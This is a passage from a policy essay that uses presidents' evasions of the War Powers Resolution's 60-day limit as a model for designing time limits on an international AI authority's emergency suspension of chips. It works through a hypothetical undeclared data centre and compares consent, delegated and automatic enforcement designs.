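The US Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto. The law was meant to let the president act first and get authorisation later. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that a president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must report this to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end the operation after 60 days unless Congress authorises it or allows more time. The president can take another 30 days if the forces need them to withdraw safely.

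Under the War Powers Resolution, a military operation is supposed to end if Congress does nothing, so a president should not be able to prolong it by delaying a vote. The resolution also states that it gives the president no new authority, yet some people read it as permission to fight for 60 days for any reason. Officials of an AI authority might come to treat a 72-hour emergency power in the same way.

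Presidents have often avoided the time limit by not formally triggering it. Grimmett (1999), in *The War Powers Resolution*, counted 76 reports to Congress in the law's first 25 years. Only one, about the seizure of the American ship Mayaguez in 1975, cited the clause that triggers the limit, and the military action was already over by the time of the report.

They have also used a narrow definition of "hostilities", a word the law leaves undefined. In 2011 the United States was still taking part in NATO's bombing of Libya when the 60 days ran out. In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011), the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the operation didn't count as hostilities because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the means used were all limited. In 2025 the Justice Department told Congress that the law didn't cover strikes on boats accused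 of smuggling drugs, Euronews (2025) reported. An official argued that most of the strikes came from drones, launched too far away for the boats' crews to hit back.

Other presidents have restarted the 60-day clock by treating a conflict as a series of separate incidents, so that each new report implied a new 60 days. The Reagan administration did this during its fighting with Iran in 1987–88, according to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*. The Biden administration did much the same with its strikes on Iranian-backed militias.

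The Trump administration used a related argument in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 May, the day of the deadline, Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, although the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and had fired on an Iranian ship on 19 April. On 7 May, American aircraft bombed two targets on the Iranian coast. An official said the bombing didn't restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026).

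Congress has also struggled to halt operations. The 1973 law lets both chambers order a withdrawal by a resolution that doesn't go to the president. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling cast doubt on this power, so Congress added a procedure in which the president can veto the resolution. Congress therefore now needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop a war the president wants to continue, although the Constitution's framers expected that a war would need majority approval to begin.

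On 23 June 2026 the Senate joined the House in directing Trump to end the fighting with Iran. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reports that this was the first time both chambers had passed such a resolution under the 1973 war powers law. The White House said the resolution had no legal force, and Trump ignored it. A similar resolution failed in the Senate by 48 votes to 51 on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Murray, in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*, reports that Democratic senators, who will have a majority from January, are considering using their power over spending instead.

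Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, argues that the time limit still has some effect. Presidents have adjusted the pace and scope of operations so they could claim to comply. Courts have dismissed lawsuits without deciding whether a president broke the limit, but a future court might rule on it. Presidents also need Congress to fund a long war, and they depend on it more the longer the war lasts.

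There is also a reasonable argument against a stricter law. Koh said that Congress had deliberately left "hostilities" vague, and that applying the time limit mechanically could end an operation when more flexibility was needed. He warned that an early American withdrawal from the Libya operation might let Muammar Gaddafi resume his attacks on civilians. But a vague law lets the president decide whether the time limit has started.

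An AI authority should therefore have someone other than the duty officer track the time limit on emergency action. Its rules should define a suspension by its effect on the target, such as chips being unable to run. A test based on danger to the enforcer, like the one used for Libya, would never cover a remote lock, because nobody can shoot at its operator. Just Security recommends defining the American law's key terms, shortening its deadline and cutting off money automatically when time runs out. For chips, the closest equivalent to the automatic cutoff is a licence that members can issue without the officer's help.

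### An undeclared data centre

Suppose satellite images and electricity records reveal a building in one member's territory that has enough power for 10,000 H100 chips but isn't on the register. Analysts suspect that the owner is ten days from finishing a banned training run that has taken nearly eight months.

The chips came from the monitored supply and need a new licence every day. (Without such controls, any design would leave the authority dependent on the host government or on force.) The host government has one of five votes and always uses it to protect the site. The other four governments have the same invented error rates as in the earlier five-state model.

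| Design | If the alarm is true | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | The run finishes in ten days, and all other states bear the risk | The owner loses nothing, but the host remains under suspicion |
| 72-hour delegated suspension | Training stops within a day, with a 1.4% chance that it resumes after the pause and puts other states at risk | The owner loses three days, with an 8.4% chance of losing another 30 |
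| Automatic enforcement | Training never starts, unless the owner has evaded the rule and put other states at risk | The owner's chips stay locked until inspectors clear them |

If emergency action requires unanimous consent, the host state can block it, however good the evidence is. This fully protects an innocent owner from the authority, but not from a rival that still believes the alarm and acts alone.

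With a delegated suspension, the duty officer stops renewing the licences before anyone votes. Three of the other four members must then approve any 30-day extension. They do so 98.6% of the time if there is a violation and 8.4% of the time if there isn't. In a wrongful three-day pause, the owner would lose 720,000 chip-hours, worth about $1.4 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A mistaken extension would add $14.4 million. Compensation would pass most of this cost to the members, which would give them a reason to vote carefully.

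The members would make a much better decision if inspectors had already seen the site. The draft superintelligence agreement requires access within 24 hours, so inspectors could report before the pause ended, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention's 108-hour deadline the host could keep them out until after the vote. Ending the pause as soon as inspectors cleared the site would encourage an innocent host to let them in early.

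Automatic enforcement could use the location check described earlier, so that each chip would lock itself unless it was near an approved server at a registered site. The chips would stop soon after the owner moved them to the secret building, even if no satellite found it. But if the owner learned to fool the check, the training would continue and no official would have the power to pause it.

A false alarm could also last longest under automatic enforcement. A weather service might move its chips and make a mistake on the registration form. A duty officer could see the mistake and renew the licence, but a fixed rule would keep the chips locked until inspectors arrived. If the fault were in the approved server's software, every data centre that relied on it could stop at the same time.

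The best arrangement may combine fixed rules for facts that chips can check reliably with delegated suspension for violations the rules miss. An officer should also be able to release chips that a rule has locked by mistake, but only for a few days, since a corrupt officer could use the same power to help a defector.

### Objections to a delegated suspension

A three-day suspension can do lasting harm. A company might lose an important customer, or its investors might panic on hearing that it was under suspicion. The authority could keep the suspension confidential until the review and pay for the lost time, but money would do little to help a government whose military data centre stopped during a crisis. A government whose chips suddenly stopped might also think that an attack had begun. Arceneaux fears this kind of misreading when states ready their nuclear forces.

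The best reply is that the power covers only training. A pause would delay the host's next model but leave its finished military systems running. This reply holds only if chips can reliably distinguish training a model from using a finished one. If they can't, members should exempt sites that also run military systems, even though a defector could then hide its training there.

A series of short suspensions could also become permanent. An officer who paused a site for three days, released it for one and then paused it again could keep it shut for about 274 days a year without asking anyone. Experience with the War Powers Resolution shows that this danger is realistic.

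Members could ban a second suspension of the same site within 90 days unless they voted for it, which would limit the officer to suspending a site for about 12 days a year without a vote. They could also require more votes for each successive extension, such as all four members other than the host for the second, though this would also end more justified suspensions. These limits should be easier to enforce than the American law, because three members could restart the chips themselves, while Congress can't order the troops home without the president's cooperation.

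The vote gives less protection if the authority controls what members know. An officer who has stopped a data centre will want the evidence to justify it, and may choose satellite images or experts that do. If the other four members all relied on the officer's report and therefore voted the same way, the chance of extending an unjustified suspension would rise from 8.4% to 30%, the same as for one member voting alone.

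The authority should therefore give members the raw evidence and let the host respond to it before they vote. A separate team should carry out the inspection. National intelligence agencies could check the authority's claims, although they may have their own reasons to mislead. Small states would still have to trust satellite data from others, and members with few technical experts would find raw data hard to interpret.

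Major powers may refuse, for technical as well as political reasons, to delegate any power that others could use against them. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc built the security processor for another's chips, a deliberate flaw in its licensing system might let the builder restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They suggest that each chip could have two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock down whenever the two disagreed. This would make it harder for either bloc to secretly free its own chips from the rules, but either could still stop the other's chips by making the processor it built disagree.

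A major power might accept a weaker version in which its own officials carried out the pause and other states verified it. The host could still refuse, but refusing would look more suspicious than turning away inspectors, because a pause reveals no secrets. In the earlier example, defectors accounted for only 9 of 27 refused inspections. If the same 9 refused a pause but only 3 innocent members did, defectors would account for three-quarters of the refusals. The other members would then have much better grounds for trade penalties within a day or two of the alarm, but they still couldn't make the host switch off its chips.
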